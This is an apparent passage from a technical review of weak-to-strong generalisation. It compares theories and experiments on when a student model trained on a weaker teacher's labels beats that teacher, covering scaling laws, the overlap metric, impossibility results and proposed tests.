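In the top row, the teacher is too narrow to learn the degree-4 component. Its labels therefore lack that component, so the student cannot learn it either and improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, however large $d$ is. In the bottom row, the teacher learns both components, but the student takes so long to learn the small one that it also learns spurious components from the teacher. The student's error is then the teacher's error to the power 5/3. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants, the student's error is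 $10^{-10}$, compared with $10^{-12}$ under the quadratic law.

In general, if the teacher is wide enough to learn every component of the truth, there is a range of stopping times at which the student's error shrinks faster than the teacher's as $d$ grows. Otherwise, this happens only if the part of the truth that the student has yet to learn is negligible compared with the teacher's error. These results assume Gaussian universality and an infinitely wide student, and the tests are simulations with up to 28 input dimensions.

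The case where the teacher cannot represent part of the target function is probably the closest to a small language model teaching a large one. But the student in this theory starts from zero and learns only from its teacher's outputs, while a pretrained student may already have the knowledge its teacher lacks.

### Weak labels and scaling laws

A scaling law describes how fast error falls as the amount of data, $n$, grows. Ten times as much data divides the error by about 3.2 if error is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, and by about 4.6 if it is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. The results of two papers seem to conflict on whether weak labels can improve the exponent.

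*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies a ridgeless linear student with more weights than labels, and finds that labels from a well-chosen teacher can be better for it than true labels. With few labels, the student underestimates the weights on strong features, and weak features that it cannot learn properly act as noise. The best teacher therefore uses larger weights than the true ones for strong features and smaller weights for weak features. A simpler teacher that uses the true weights but leaves out the weakest features can also beat true labels.

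However, the improvement does not change the exponent of $n$ in the student's error, where $n$ is the number of labels. Suppose the variance of feature $i$ is $i^{-2}$ and its contribution to the truth is $i^{-1.5}$. The student's error is then proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, whether the labels are true or come from the best possible teacher. When the student has at least as many labels as weights, true labels are the best choice.

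Ildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10, using labels from three small convolutional networks of different sizes. Each time, the student was more accurate than its teacher but less accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on true labels. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the advantage over true labels, which is the theory's more surprising claim. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that this is because the small networks did not select features in the way the theory requires.

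Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its teacher. Both are random-feature networks trained with ridge regression, and the teacher's labels contain noise that does not shrink as the data grow. The improvement is possible only if the teacher is badly tuned. The table applies their formulas to one example, in which feature variances fall as $i^{-2}$ and the best exponent is 2/3. It shows how each error changes when the number of true labels, $n$, grows by a factor of 1,000, assuming wide enough networks and at least as many weak labels as true ones.

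| Teacher's ridge penalty | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to $n^{-2/3}$ (optimal) | divided by 100 | divided by 100 |
| proportional to $n^{-1}$ | divided by 32 | divided by 100 |
| proportional to $n^{-2}$ | does not shrink | divided by 100 |

In the last row, the teacher's penalty is so small that the teacher fits noise however much data it has. The student's larger penalty filters out that noise, as in Moniri and Hassani's analysis. Wu and colleagues prove that a student can always improve the exponent when noise dominates the teacher's error, and can sometimes improve it when bias dominates.

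They attribute the contrast with the earlier result to ridge regularisation and the number of features. But the two papers also compare the student with different models:

| | Ildiz and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the same student trained on true labels | the student's own teacher |
| Data counted by $n$ | the student's labels | the teacher's true labels |
| Regularisation | none | ridge, with a free choice of penalty |
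| Noise in the labels | must fade as $n$ grows | constant |

The claims are therefore compatible, because Ildiz and colleagues do not rule out a student that improves faster than a poor teacher, and Wu and colleagues do not find one that improves faster than the best model trained on true labels. Wu and colleagues also prove that the best exponents for teacher and student are equal. In their result, the student can improve the exponent only if the teacher fits more directions than the student does. The teacher is thus "weak" in the unusual sense that it fits too many directions, rather than having too little capacity.

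Wu and colleagues tested their error formula on synthetic data and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The measured errors of random-feature students closely matched the predictions as the number of features, the penalty and the sample size varied, even though the formula's assumptions do not strictly hold for real images. But the formula needs the feature variances and the true function as inputs. The researchers estimated both from a large dataset, and anyone with that much labelled data could measure the student's error directly.

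### Networks that learn their features

Burns and colleagues got better results when they trained the whole student, which changes its features as well as its final layer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its features by gradient descent. Each input contains noise and two signals, each of which can be easy or hard. A hard signal indicates the same class whether it appears as a pattern or as the pattern's negative. The teacher is a linear network, for which these two forms cancel out, so it can only guess on inputs whose signals are both hard. If those are 30% of inputs, its error is about 15%. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can learn both forms separately. It learns the hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy one, as in Shin and colleagues' account.

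The outcome depends on the number of weak labels. With relatively few, the student fits them all, including the errors. This overfitting is benign above a certain number of labels, which quadruples if the share of inputs with both signals halves. With abundant labels, the student learns the signals before it memorises any noise, and early in training it gives the correct answer on every training example that the teacher mislabelled. In simulations with a teacher at 85% accuracy, a student with 75 weak labels ended up about as accurate as its teacher, and one with 2,000 became more accurate. With 20,000, the student was almost perfect early in training and then got worse. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but not the later decline.

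They also tested the theory on altered MNIST images. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, replaced the borders with noise, and joined pairs of even or odd digits. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. A small network trained on 500 true labels taught a convolutional network, with these average accuracies over five runs:

| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain (points) | Standard deviation of student |
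|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 | 1.2 |

Oh and colleagues interpret the rise and fall of the gain as a transition from harmful to benign overfitting and then to abundant data. The pattern fits this interpretation, but with five runs per row, only the gain at 1,000 labels clearly exceeds the random variation. The researchers also designed the images to match the theory.

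*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) adds pretraining, which the results above leave out. The student learns a reward that is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has already narrowed each direction to an $s$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. The teacher has learned only one of the tasks. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find that task's direction from about $s^{3/2}$ examples labelled by the teacher, a number that does not depend on $d$. This makes precise the idea that weak labels bring out what the student learned in pretraining.

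The student also keeps the features for its other tasks if those tasks have enough of its units. In a simulation with $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$, the units for the taught task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction after 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. The units for the other task stayed at about 1. When Awano and Suzuki trained the same student on true labels instead, the other task's units drifted towards the taught task, and the taught task's units had not converged after 20 million steps.

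This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than true ones, because the student with weak labels had two advantages that the student with true labels lacked. It trained mostly on inputs from the relevant subspace and on a non-linear transformation of the teacher's output. The theorem also does not establish a gain on the taught task, because the teacher's errors limit the accuracy that the theorem guarantees for the student's direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it keeps abilities that the teacher never had. They do not analyse the final layer, so their theory gives no formula for the student's true error.

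## Predicting the outcome from model representations without true labels

The exact error formulas for random-feature models require the true function, so they can't be used on an unlabelled task. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a similar formula for pretrained models and replaces its label-dependent part with a number computable from unlabelled inputs. Its central result is that the student inherits the teacher's errors in directions that the student's main features capture but the teacher's do not.

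### Errors that pass from teacher to student

In this theory, both models keep their pretrained representations fixed and fit a linear final layer by ridge regression. The student trains on the teacher's labels for $n$ inputs, and the strong ceiling trains on the true labels for the same inputs. The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's.

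If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap almost equals the student's true error. With little regularisation and well-behaved features, the student's error is roughly the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error, so a gap of 0.10 and a ceiling error of 0.05 give a student error of about 0.15. Without those conditions, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.29 for the same values.

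The theory splits each representation into a principal part and a remainder. The principal part consists of the directions in which a sample of $n$ inputs accurately reflects the population. The remainder has to be very small, or spread so evenly over so many directions that it shows no pattern across inputs. A representation with a few features of variance 1 and an enormous number of low-variance noise features meets this condition. The noise features have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, as in the earlier example of benign overfitting.

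A model's principal kernel $K$ is an $n \times n$ table of similarities. Each entry is the inner product of the model's principal features for two of the inputs. Xue and colleagues turn each kernel into a matrix

$$P = \tfrac1n K\left(\tfrac1n K + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ combines the ridge penalty with the similar effect of the remainder. Multiplying a list of labels by $P$ leaves the part that the model can learn. In a direction where $K/n$ has strength $\lambda$, this is a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$, the same shrinkage as in ordinary ridge regression.

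Write $P_w$ for the teacher's matrix, $P_s$ for the student's and $y$ for the list of true labels. The main theorem then states that, up to an error that vanishes as the data grow,

$$\text{prediction gap} = \frac1n\,\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\rVert^2$$

The factor $I-P_w$ keeps the part of the labels that the teacher fails to learn, and $P_s$ keeps as much of that part as the student can express. The table shows the effect for four directions, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a strength of 0.9 wherever a model has the direction.

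| Models with the direction | Share the teacher misses | Share the student can express | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Student only | 100% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Teacher only | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the last two rows, the student and the ceiling agree because neither can use the direction, although both may be wrong.

An example from the same paper shows how much of its teacher's error a student can avoid. The student's one principal feature is the truth, $y$, with variance 1. The teacher's is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is unrelated noise. The teacher's best fit to the truth is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, so it misses $0.4y$ and adds $0.49\zeta$, for a total error of $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. The student has no principal feature for $\zeta$, so its error is only the 0.16 from the missing $0.4y$. Both models also have many noise features,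 which let the student fit the weak labels on its training inputs almost perfectly, so this is another case of benign overfitting. The student's error is the square of its teacher's, as in the quadratic law for random-feature networks.

### Removing the labels from the formula

The theorem still contains $y$. To remove it, Xue and colleagues take the worst case over all possible lists of labels:

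$$\text{prediction gap} \;\le\; \text{average squared label}\times\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert^2$$

again up to a vanishing error. The norm on the right is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This is the overlap metric, which lies between 0 and 1.

The bound assumes the worst-case labels, so it can be far above the actual prediction gap. For the four directions in the table, the metric is 0.90 whatever the labels are. If the labels have an average square of 1, the bound is 0.81, but the actual gap is 0.008 when they lie entirely in the direction that both models have and 0.81 when they lie entirely in the direction that only the student has. In the example with $\zeta$, the bound is 0.40, which is no better than the teacher's own error. A second version of the metric, $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert$, gives the correct 0.16 there, but its bound also depends on the ceiling's error.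 The two versions performed about equally well in experiments.

To compute the metric, a researcher runs both pretrained models on the same unlabelled inputs and records their representations. To approximate the principal part, the researcher keeps only the directions whose variance is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest. The researcher then builds the two kernels, converts them into $P_w$ and $P_s$ with chosen values of $\beta$, and computes the norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$. Unlike the misfit, the metric requires no fine-tuning.

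This procedure is straightforward when only the final layer is trained, because the last-layer features are the representation. When the whole model is trained, there is no fixed representation, so Xue and colleagues normalise the pretrained model's activations at each of several layers and keep the coordinates that vary most. They describe this as a simple heuristic, and it gave better results in that setting than last-layer features.

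### Tests on molecules and text

The molecular experiment used MolBERT and the same three datasets as Charikar and colleagues, but 150 teachers instead of eight. The teachers were two-layer transformers of three widths, with 1 to 50 passes of pretraining. The text experiments used 50 language models as teachers and two as students.

| | Molecules | Text, final layer only | Text, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
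| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Teachers | 150 | 22 | 28 |
| Tasks | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | two sets of moral judgements, Justice and Commonsense | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA |
| Choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 0.1 throughout | one set of values for both tasks | tuned separately for each task |

Xue and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the metric and the student's true error on all eight tasks, including the classification tasks, although the theorem concerns regression.

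The reported correlations for whole-model training are the least trustworthy, because they are the best of 98 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on each dataset. Finding the best combination requires the students' true errors, which the metric is supposed to predict. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, above the threshold of about 0.38 for statistical significance with 28 independent teachers. The teachers were not fully independent, since seven came from the LaMini family, but the relationship is unlikely to be just a result of tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

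The choice of values mattered more with the embedding models (language models that turn texts into vectors), where some combinations gave much weaker correlations. The molecular result is the cleanest because the same values worked on all three datasets. But no single choice covers all the experiments. The teacher's $\beta$ was 0.0001 for the embedding models, 0.1 for the molecules and between 0.2 and 8 for whole-model training. Part of this variation probably reflects the different scales of the representations, but someone with a new task and no labels still has no rule for choosing the values.

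The metric predicts student performance better than model size does. In the molecular experiment, some teachers of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128, probably because they had more pretraining, and the metric captured these differences. In the Qwen experiment, the student's error correlated strongly with the metric but poorly with the number of activations and the number of principal directions. That comparison covered only teachers with up to 8,000 activations (10,000 on SciQ). Narrowing the range of sizes tends to weaken correlations with size, so size might correlate more strongly with the error across all 28 teachers.

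The published comparison leaves out a more serious alternative, the teacher's accuracy. A teacher with better features makes fewer mistakes and therefore passes fewer on, so ranking teachers by accuracy might work equally well. The labels needed for that ranking usually exist, because the teacher was trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that differences between the models' errors matter in addition to accuracy, but the experiments with the overlap metric do not show whether it captures those differences.

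### Two truths behind the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai prove that no metric computed from model representations without true labels can predict the outcome on every task. In their coin-flip example, the teacher outputs $2u+z+v$ and the student discards $v$. The gain is −1 if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, because $v$ is correct, and 3 if the truth is $-(\tfrac12u+v)$, because $v$ is an error. The overlap metric has the same value in both cases because it does not depend on the truth.

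Training would be unlikely to produce this teacher. The average square of its outputs is 6, compared with 1.25 for the truth, and a ridge regression fitted to plenty of true labels never has a larger average square than the truth. The theorem of Xue and colleagues assumes a teacher trained by ridge regression, so it excludes this example, but the same ambiguity arises for teachers the theorem allows.

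In the earlier example with $\zeta$, where $a$ is the student's feature, the teacher's output of $0.6a+0.49\zeta$ is the best fit to the truth if the truth is $a$. It is also the best fit if the truth is $0.6a+0.49\zeta$, which would make the teacher perfect. The student learns $0.6a$ in both cases.

| | Truth is $a$ | Truth is the teacher's output |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.40 | 0 |
| Student's error | 0.16 | 0.24 |
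| Gain | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Ceiling's error | 0 | 0.24 |
| Prediction gap | 0.16 | 0 |

In the second column, the prediction gap is zero, yet the student is worse than its teacher. Training on true labels would have produced the same inadequate model, so using weak labels did not reduce the student's performance.

Li and Cai work out when knowing the teacher's training rule removes the ambiguity. If the rule is known, the teacher's outputs reveal only the part of the true function that its features can express. Unlabelled data therefore determine the student's gain over the teacher only if the function that the student learns has no component in the unrevealed part. If the teacher fits unlimited true labels by least squares, a student that meets this condition cannot improve on the teacher. Any information the student discards is correct, so its error is the teacher's error plus the misfit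 between the two.

Realisability, the assumption that the student can represent the truth, is more useful. If it holds, only the first column of the table is possible and the gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. But the assumption cannot be checked with unlabelled data.

### What a few true labels add

The formula for a linear student's gain has two terms. A researcher can compute the first, the misfit, from unlabelled data. The second, the average product of the truth and the discarded part, cannot be computed from unlabelled data alone. A researcher can estimate it by multiplying each available true label by the discarded part for that input and averaging the results.

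In the coin-flip example, the standard error of the estimated gain is $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ noise-free labels. With 16 labels it is 0.25, so a gain of −1 is four standard errors below zero. Comparing the two models' squared errors directly on the labelled inputs would take 208 labels to reach the same precision if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, and 464 if it is its negative. The direct comparison is noisier because it estimates the average squares of the two models' outputs from a few labelled inputs, even though unlabelled data give these averages almost exactly.

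The number of labels needed depends mainly on how close the gain is to zero. Halving the gain quadruples the number required. Under the general guarantee of Li and Cai, about 3,000 labels are enough to establish the sign of a gain of 0.1 at 95% confidence, if the products have a standard deviation of 1 and roughly normal tails. Doing so for ten teachers at once takes about 4,800.

These figures are conservative because teachers whose students discard similar things share most of the uncertainty. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to keep the chance of any wrong sign at 10%. As the number of teachers rose from 2 to 256, the number of labels needed stayed between 100 and 110 when the discarded parts were identical, but rose from 175 to 749 when they were independent.

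Labels on randomly chosen inputs can also miss rare cases. If one input in 1,000 belongs to an unusual type, a random sample of 100 labelled inputs has a 90% chance of including none. The average product could depend heavily on that type, and more labels on ordinary inputs would not reveal this. The guarantees rule this out by assuming that extreme products are very rare.

### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

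A teacher's errors harm a linear student only if the student can express them. Suppose one teacher has an error of 100.01, of which the student would inherit 0.01, and a second has an error of 1.01, of which the student would inherit 1. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination of the two puts 99% of the weight on the second teacher, and the student inherits an error of 0.98. The combination that minimises the student's inherited error puts 99% of the weight on the first teacher, and the student inherits 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large.

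The same difference affects whether adding another teacher helps. Suppose the student can express $u$ but not $v$, and the first teacher's error is $u+v$. Adding a second teacher with error $2v$ cannot make the combined labels more accurate, but the student inherits none of that teacher's error. Adding a teacher with error $u-v$ instead can halve the error of the combined labels, but it does not help the student, which inherits the error $u$ whatever the weights.

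Unlabelled data do not determine the best weights either. Another teacher in the coin-flip example outputs $-2u+z-v$. The table gives the student's error for different mixtures of the two teachers.

| Weight on $2u+z+v$ | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-(\tfrac12u+v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| 5/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without labels, equal weights are the safest choice, though they do 0.25 worse than the best weights in either case. A realisability assumption would not help in general, because it determines the gain of each mixture but not which mixture produces the best student.

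With labels, the expected extra error from choosing the teachers' weights depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's representation. For $m$ teachers and $n$ labels, the expected excess error over the best weights is at most $(m-1)/n$ times a bound on the average squared label. With eight teachers, 100 labels and a bound of 1, that is 0.07. Training a final layer on 768 features from 100 labels would be far harder.

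With enough true labels, the teachers become unnecessary. Suppose the label noise has variance 1, the true function effectively depends on 500 features, and the best mixture of eight teachers leaves an error of 0.1. With 1,000 labels, using them to weight the teachers gives an error of about 0.11, while training on the labels alone gives at least 0.5. Above roughly 4,900 labels, training on the labels alone may be better. These comparisons assume normally distributed features and exclude methods that use the labels both to weight the teachers and to correct the student afterwards.

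### Trends without guarantees

The experiments and the impossibility proof are compatible because they concern different sets of tasks. Xue and colleagues compared teachers for one student on one task at a time, so the ceiling's error was constant and only the prediction gap varied. If the truth lies mainly in the student's principal directions, a teacher that covers those directions better will usually produce a better student, and the metric can track this trend without labels. Li and Cai allow every truth that is consistent with the unlabelled data, including truths mostly outside the student's features. Their proof does not show that such truths are common. Still, high correlations on eight tasks do not establish that a ninth will be similar, and checking this requires labels.

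The two papers therefore meet different standards of prediction:

| | Overlap metric, no labels | Li and Cai, no labels | Li and Cai, with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | No | Impossible without further assumptions | Yes, with a margin of error |
| Sign of the gain | No | Impossible without further assumptions | Yes, if the gain exceeds the margin |
| Ranking | Of teachers for a fixed student and task, by the student's error; supported by experiments, not guaranteed | Impossible without further assumptions | Yes, with a small expected excess error |
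| Valid upper limit | On the prediction gap only, if the theory's assumptions hold | Impossible without further assumptions | Yes, at a stated confidence, if the teacher's error is known |

Li and Cai's results apply to linear students trained with squared loss, and all their experiments are synthetic. When all of a language model's weights are trained, the student's output is no longer a fixed linear function of the weak labels, so the proof no longer covers their estimate of the gain, which reduces the need for true labels. Directly comparing teacher and student on labelled examples remains valid. The overlap metric is most useful before that comparison, when there are many possible teachers and training a student on each would take a lot of compute.

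## Experiments that could confirm or refute the theory

An experiment can refute the claim that real models meet the theorem's assumptions closely enough for its prediction to hold, but it cannot refute the theorem itself if the theorem is correct. Much of the published evidence, especially the plots of gain against misfit, would look similar whether or not that claim were true.

### Why gain against misfit is weak evidence

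These plots have one point for each teacher-student pair. Both coordinates come from the same two sets of predictions, so they tend to rise together even when the student has learned nothing from its teacher.

Consider a strong ceiling, which has never seen a weak label. Suppose its squared error is 0.05 and is uncorrelated with the errors of three teachers. If we treat it as the "student" of each, we get:

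| Teacher's error | Misfit between ceiling and teacher | Ceiling's lead over teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The points lie on a straight line just below the diagonal, with a correlation of 1, even though no weak-to-strong learning took place. Anyone who plots gain against misfit for students should therefore make the same plot for the ceiling as a placebo test.

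In binary classification, the gain is the misfit times $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. If $p$ is two thirds for every pair, the gain is always a third of the misfit and the correlation is again 1. The slope is more informative than the correlation because $p$ can be calculated from it.

For a linear student that can represent the truth, the equality of gain and misfit follows from geometry alone, so plotting one against the other hardly tests the theory. Li and Cai prove that the equality holds for every truth and every teacher only if the student is an exact least-squares fit. Ridge regression and early stopping can break it. For example, if the teacher is perfect and the student shrinks its outputs by 10%, the misfit is 1% of the truth's average square and the gain is minus 1%. Regularised students therefore test the theory better than least-squares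 students, because their gain can differ from their misfit.

### What a stronger test needs

In a strong test, the researcher records a numerical prediction before training the student, such as "the gain will be between 3 and 5 points". Many of the theorems contain unspecified constants, so the researcher has to estimate these on some teacher-student pairs and then keep them fixed. The researcher has to choose the settings of the overlap metric in the same way.

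The pairs used for the final test should involve new tasks and new model families. Goel and colleagues' 180 runs came from only seven models and 15 tasks, so a random split would put the same models and tasks in both the fitting and test sets. A formula could then do well on the test set just by encoding which tasks have large gains.

The prediction also has to beat simple rules. One is that the student will recover 46% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, the average in Goel and colleagues' runs. Another is that better teachers produce better students. This rule may be hard to beat, because Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that teacher and student performance have a strong positive correlation.

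Finally, the researcher should change only one assumed quantity at a time, which comparing small students with large ones does not do.

### Random errors and natural errors

One experiment changes the structure of the teacher's errors without changing their number. A researcher flips true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the teacher's, then trains one student on these labels and another on the real weak labels. If students improve on their teachers only by averaging out noise, the two students should do equally well. If they improve by failing to express some of the teacher's errors, the student trained on random errors should do much better. Burns and colleagues take up this comparison in their appendices.

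In Goel and colleagues' runs, the average teacher was wrong on 20.8% of questions. A student trained on enough labels with random errors at that rate should come close to the ceiling, with a PGR near 100% instead of 46%. Yao and colleagues' run with 30% of the weak labels inverted is consistent with this. At most 70% of those labels can have been right, so even with the standard loss the student was at least 11.7 points more accurate than its labels, compared with 3.3 points in Goel and colleagues' runs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ.

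PGR fell almost to zero when Burns and colleagues put the teacher's answer in the prompt, which made every error easy to copy. A theory that predicts the gain from the teacher's error rate alone therefore cannot be right.

### Spurious correlations

The most informative existing test is in Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. In photographs of birds, for example, waterbirds mostly appear over water, and the minority group consists of birds on an unusual background for their type. The paper varies the share of minority examples separately in the teacher's and the student's training data.

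Their theory assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the teacher's errors come from noise in its training labels. In the simplest case, the two models encode the groups in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited weak labels. The gain is then proportional to

$$k + m\left[(e-t)^2 - (s-t)^2\right]$$

where $t$, $s$ and $e$ are the minority shares in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data. The number $k$ counts the teacher's group-related features, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features. With $k=1$, $m=20$ and a balanced test set, the formula gives:

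| Minority share in student's data | Teacher trained with 5% minority | Teacher trained with 50% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05 | −3.05 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing the student's data should therefore raise the gain if the teacher's data were balanced and lower it if they were not. The misfit theorem assumes that the student is tested on the same kind of data it trained on, so the negative entry does not contradict it. If $e$ equals $s$, the formula gives $k$, which is positive.

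Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with teacher-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only the final layer. Averaged over all pairs, the results matched the prediction. With a teacher trained on balanced data, the gain rose as the student's data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on the original data, in which minority groups made up 0% to 5%, the gain was positive when the student's data had the same minority share and fell as the minority share in the student's data rose towards 50%.

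A prediction that an effect will reverse direction is much harder to satisfy by accident than a prediction of a positive correlation. But the test on real images checked only the direction of the effect, and only simulations tested the theory's numerical predictions. Two more familiar effects could also produce the pattern. A teacher that relies on the background mislabels more minority examples, so adding them makes the weak labels less accurate. A student that sees few minority examples may learn to rely on the background itself. A stronger test would compare the formula with a baseline that includes both effects.

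The same paper offers a remedy, which is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Liu and colleagues argue that, when the teacher's data are unbalanced and the student's are balanced, the selection helps by removing minority examples. If so, it should help more there than in the opposite case, where the theory favours keeping them. The measured benefit of the selection, in points of accuracy, was:

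| | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced teacher, balanced student data | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Balanced teacher, unbalanced student data | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The benefit was larger in the first case on only two of the four datasets, so although the remedy works, these results give little support to that explanation of why.

### Unfamiliar data

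Jeon and colleagues trained teachers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used them to label ImageNet-C, a set of photographs that each have one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. For each kind, they trained a student on the teacher's labels and tested it on images with the same corruption. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 corruptions.

The misfit theorem allows the teacher to be any function, so the teacher's unfamiliarity with the images does not explain why these students failed to improve as the theorem would predict. Either their representations were inadequate for corrupted images, or they had too few examples, or accuracy did not follow the loss that the theorem concerns. Measuring the ceiling's error and the misfit for each corruption would help to narrow this down.

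Corruption changes both the teacher's labels and the student's features, so the experiment does not isolate one assumption. Each corrupted photograph has a clean original, so the two effects could be tested separately by having the teacher label the originals while the student trains on the corrupted versions, and then the reverse. If students fail only when their own images are corrupted, the problem lies in their representations.

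### More and less pretraining

Most of the exact formulas leave out pretraining. Yao and colleagues varied it by training students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open models, with a fixed 1-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as the student. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, with 4,000 weak labels and five random seeds. Students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their teacher. Students from later checkpoints improved, then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

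The researchers also compared how well two measures predict the student's accuracy: the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss, and the accuracy of a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the checkpoint's features with true labels. The table gives the share of variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for ($R^2$).

| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
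| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe does better in three of the four cases, but on OLMo harmlessness the loss has the stronger rank correlation (0.47 against 0.39 in absolute value). Including a baseline makes this more useful than a correlation alone. But a linear probe trained on true labels is almost a strong ceiling, so the result may mean only that students with better ceilings are more accurate. The probe correlations also cover the first 50 checkpoints, when most measures of a model improve together, so the number of pretraining steps would be another good baseline.

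Yao and colleagues' simulations vary one quantity at a time. They represent the truth as a direction in a 200-dimensional space, and the teacher's direction has an alignment of 0.5 with it, where 1 is perfect. Students that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat the teacher. Those that started at 0.7 or above soon beat it, but their error then slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

This agrees with the theory's account of pretraining as a good starting point. But for three example activation functions, the theorem guarantees success only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, while an alignment of 0.7 is about 46 degrees away. In a separate simulation, the favourable region extended to about 50 degrees. Successes that far out are consistent with the theorem but do not test it, because a failure there would not refute it.

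### The same imitation with a worse result

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study distillation, which means training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In their model, the truth contains a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent, and they vary only the strength of this factor. The student learns only from the teacher, so the factor does not affect training, and the student matches the teacher equally well at every strength, but its true error rises as the factor gets stronger.

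Hara and Hino calculated the errors for true functions with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. With no hidden factor, the student's true error equalled its imitation error. With the hidden factor at its highest strength and 12 hidden units in the true function, the true error was about 0.27 higher than the imitation error, with both measured as half the average squared difference. Increasing the student's capacity barely changed this gap.

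The calculation gives a clear reason not to judge a student by how well it matches its teacher, but it is weaker evidence about the gain. Most of the added error comes from the larger average square of the truth, which also appears in the teacher's true error and so cancels when we subtract one error from the other. The result is also a mathematical consequence of the set-up, since Hara and Hino computed each training run once and compared the same student with several truths. It shows what can happen, but not how often real teachers lack something important.

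### Experiments that would separate the theories

**Moving the errors.** A researcher can choose which of the teacher's errors the student is able to copy. Start with a regression task that a linear layer on the student's features can solve almost perfectly. Take any unrelated function of the inputs and regress it on those features. The fitted part is an error the student can represent, and the remainder is one it cannot. Adding both parts to the true values, in chosen amounts, gives artificial weak labels:

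| Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Expected misfit | Expected gain | Expected student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Geometry guarantees these results for a linear student, so a proper test must train the whole model on the same labels, with the remainder rescaled until the misfit is again 0.10 in each row. If the gain then differs between rows by more than it varies between seeds, misfit does not determine the gain for models trained this way.

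Varying the direction of the teacher's error while keeping its total size fixed would show how much direction matters. In an example by Li and Cai, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 if the larger part of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 otherwise.

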